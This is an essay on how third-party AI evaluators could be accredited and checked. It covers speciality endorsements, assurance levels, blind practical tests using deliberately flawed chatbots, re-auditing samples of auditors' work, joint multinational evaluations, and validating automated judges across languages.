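*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several grades of accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialities. The non-profit could then qualify to test agents without proving that it could assess biological weapons or a company's management. A buyer could put together a team with the right endorsements. The proposal also supports subcontracting and joint bids, which would let several small evaluators take on a job too broad for any one of them.

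By contrast, its four assurance levels apply to the audit rather than the auditor. This should help an unknown evaluator, because their careful report on a narrow question would carry the same label as a similar report from METR.

But evaluators need deeper access from the developer, as well as skill, to reach a higher level. If buyers or regulators start asking for AAL-2 routinely, the work will go to evaluators that developers already trust. Buyers could avoid this by choosing the level that fits the claim. The health-advice company needs to know whether its chatbot recognises emergencies, and would gain nothing from paying for a review of the model developer's security.

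Standards can exclude newcomers even when nobody intends it. Adan and colleagues observe that minimum standards, including AEF-1, have come mainly from organisations that already have the resources to meet them. They were able to compare eight projects with an African evaluator against AEF-1. None documented all its conditions, though they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. A regulator that made such a standard compulsory immediately would exclude most of the people who might expand the field.

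### Design choices and their costs

A shared testing scheme can lower the barriers to joining, or it can check its members more strictly. Doing both costs money, which has to come from somewhere other than the fees that small members pay.

| Design choice | Problem it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Accredit evaluators for one speciality at a time | Small teams lack the full range of skills | Buyers have to read what the label covers |
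| Accept a practical test in place of a track record | Newcomers cannot win a first contract | Someone has to build the test and keep it secret |
| Repeat a random sample of accredited firms' work | Accreditation becomes a formality | The scheme pays for some tests twice |
| End a result's validity when the product changes | Buyers rely on outdated results | Developers have to retest more often |
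| Let each member lead and run one part of a joint test | The lead organisation controls everything | The test takes longer and is harder to keep consistent |
| Check automated judges in every language | Scores are wrong for some users | Fluent speakers have to read a sample of answers |

A practical test seems the fairest way to assess a newcomer. Laboratories already prove their accuracy by analysing samples whose contents only the examiner knows. An accrediting body could test evaluators in the same way, using ten chatbots, some of which it had trained to give dangerous advice in certain situations. An evaluator that guessed would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of classifying all ten correctly. The test would measure skill directly, and a four-person team could pass it as easily as a large firm. The accrediting body would need new chatbots regularly, since evaluators might tell each other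 what they had found.

An evaluator that passes once may still become less careful when a client is paying. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. It also proposes that companies, donors, investors and insurers fund public assessments of the quality of auditors' work. If a firm charges $20,000 per test, repeating 5% of its work would add an average of $1,000 to the price of each test. That is a modest increase for a buyer, but the body would also need staff skilled enough to find mistakes, and would have to hire them from the same small pool as everyone else.

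Adan and colleagues suggest that every member of a joint exercise should lead the testing for at least one type of harm, including its scoring, and have its own access to the models and computing. They also say members should have written terms covering several years and the right to publish separately. Kenya's position in the third exercise partly met some of these conditions. It contributed regional tasks and was credited as a co-author, but it had no documented right to run the tests again.

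Giving every member full control would be expensive, and if each used its own scoring method, nobody could compare the results. A reasonable compromise is that all members run a small common set of tasks in the same way and each adds its own set. Members that cannot afford the computing could use the lead's machines, as long as they decide when their own tasks run and can see the complete records.

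Checking the judges is among the cheaper improvements. If fluent speakers marked 100 answers in each of ten languages, at three minutes an answer, the work would take 50 hours. If a judge's marks differed from theirs on 15 of the 100 answers in a language, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between 8% and 22%. That is precise enough to show which languages need a better judge or more human marking before anyone publishes the scores.
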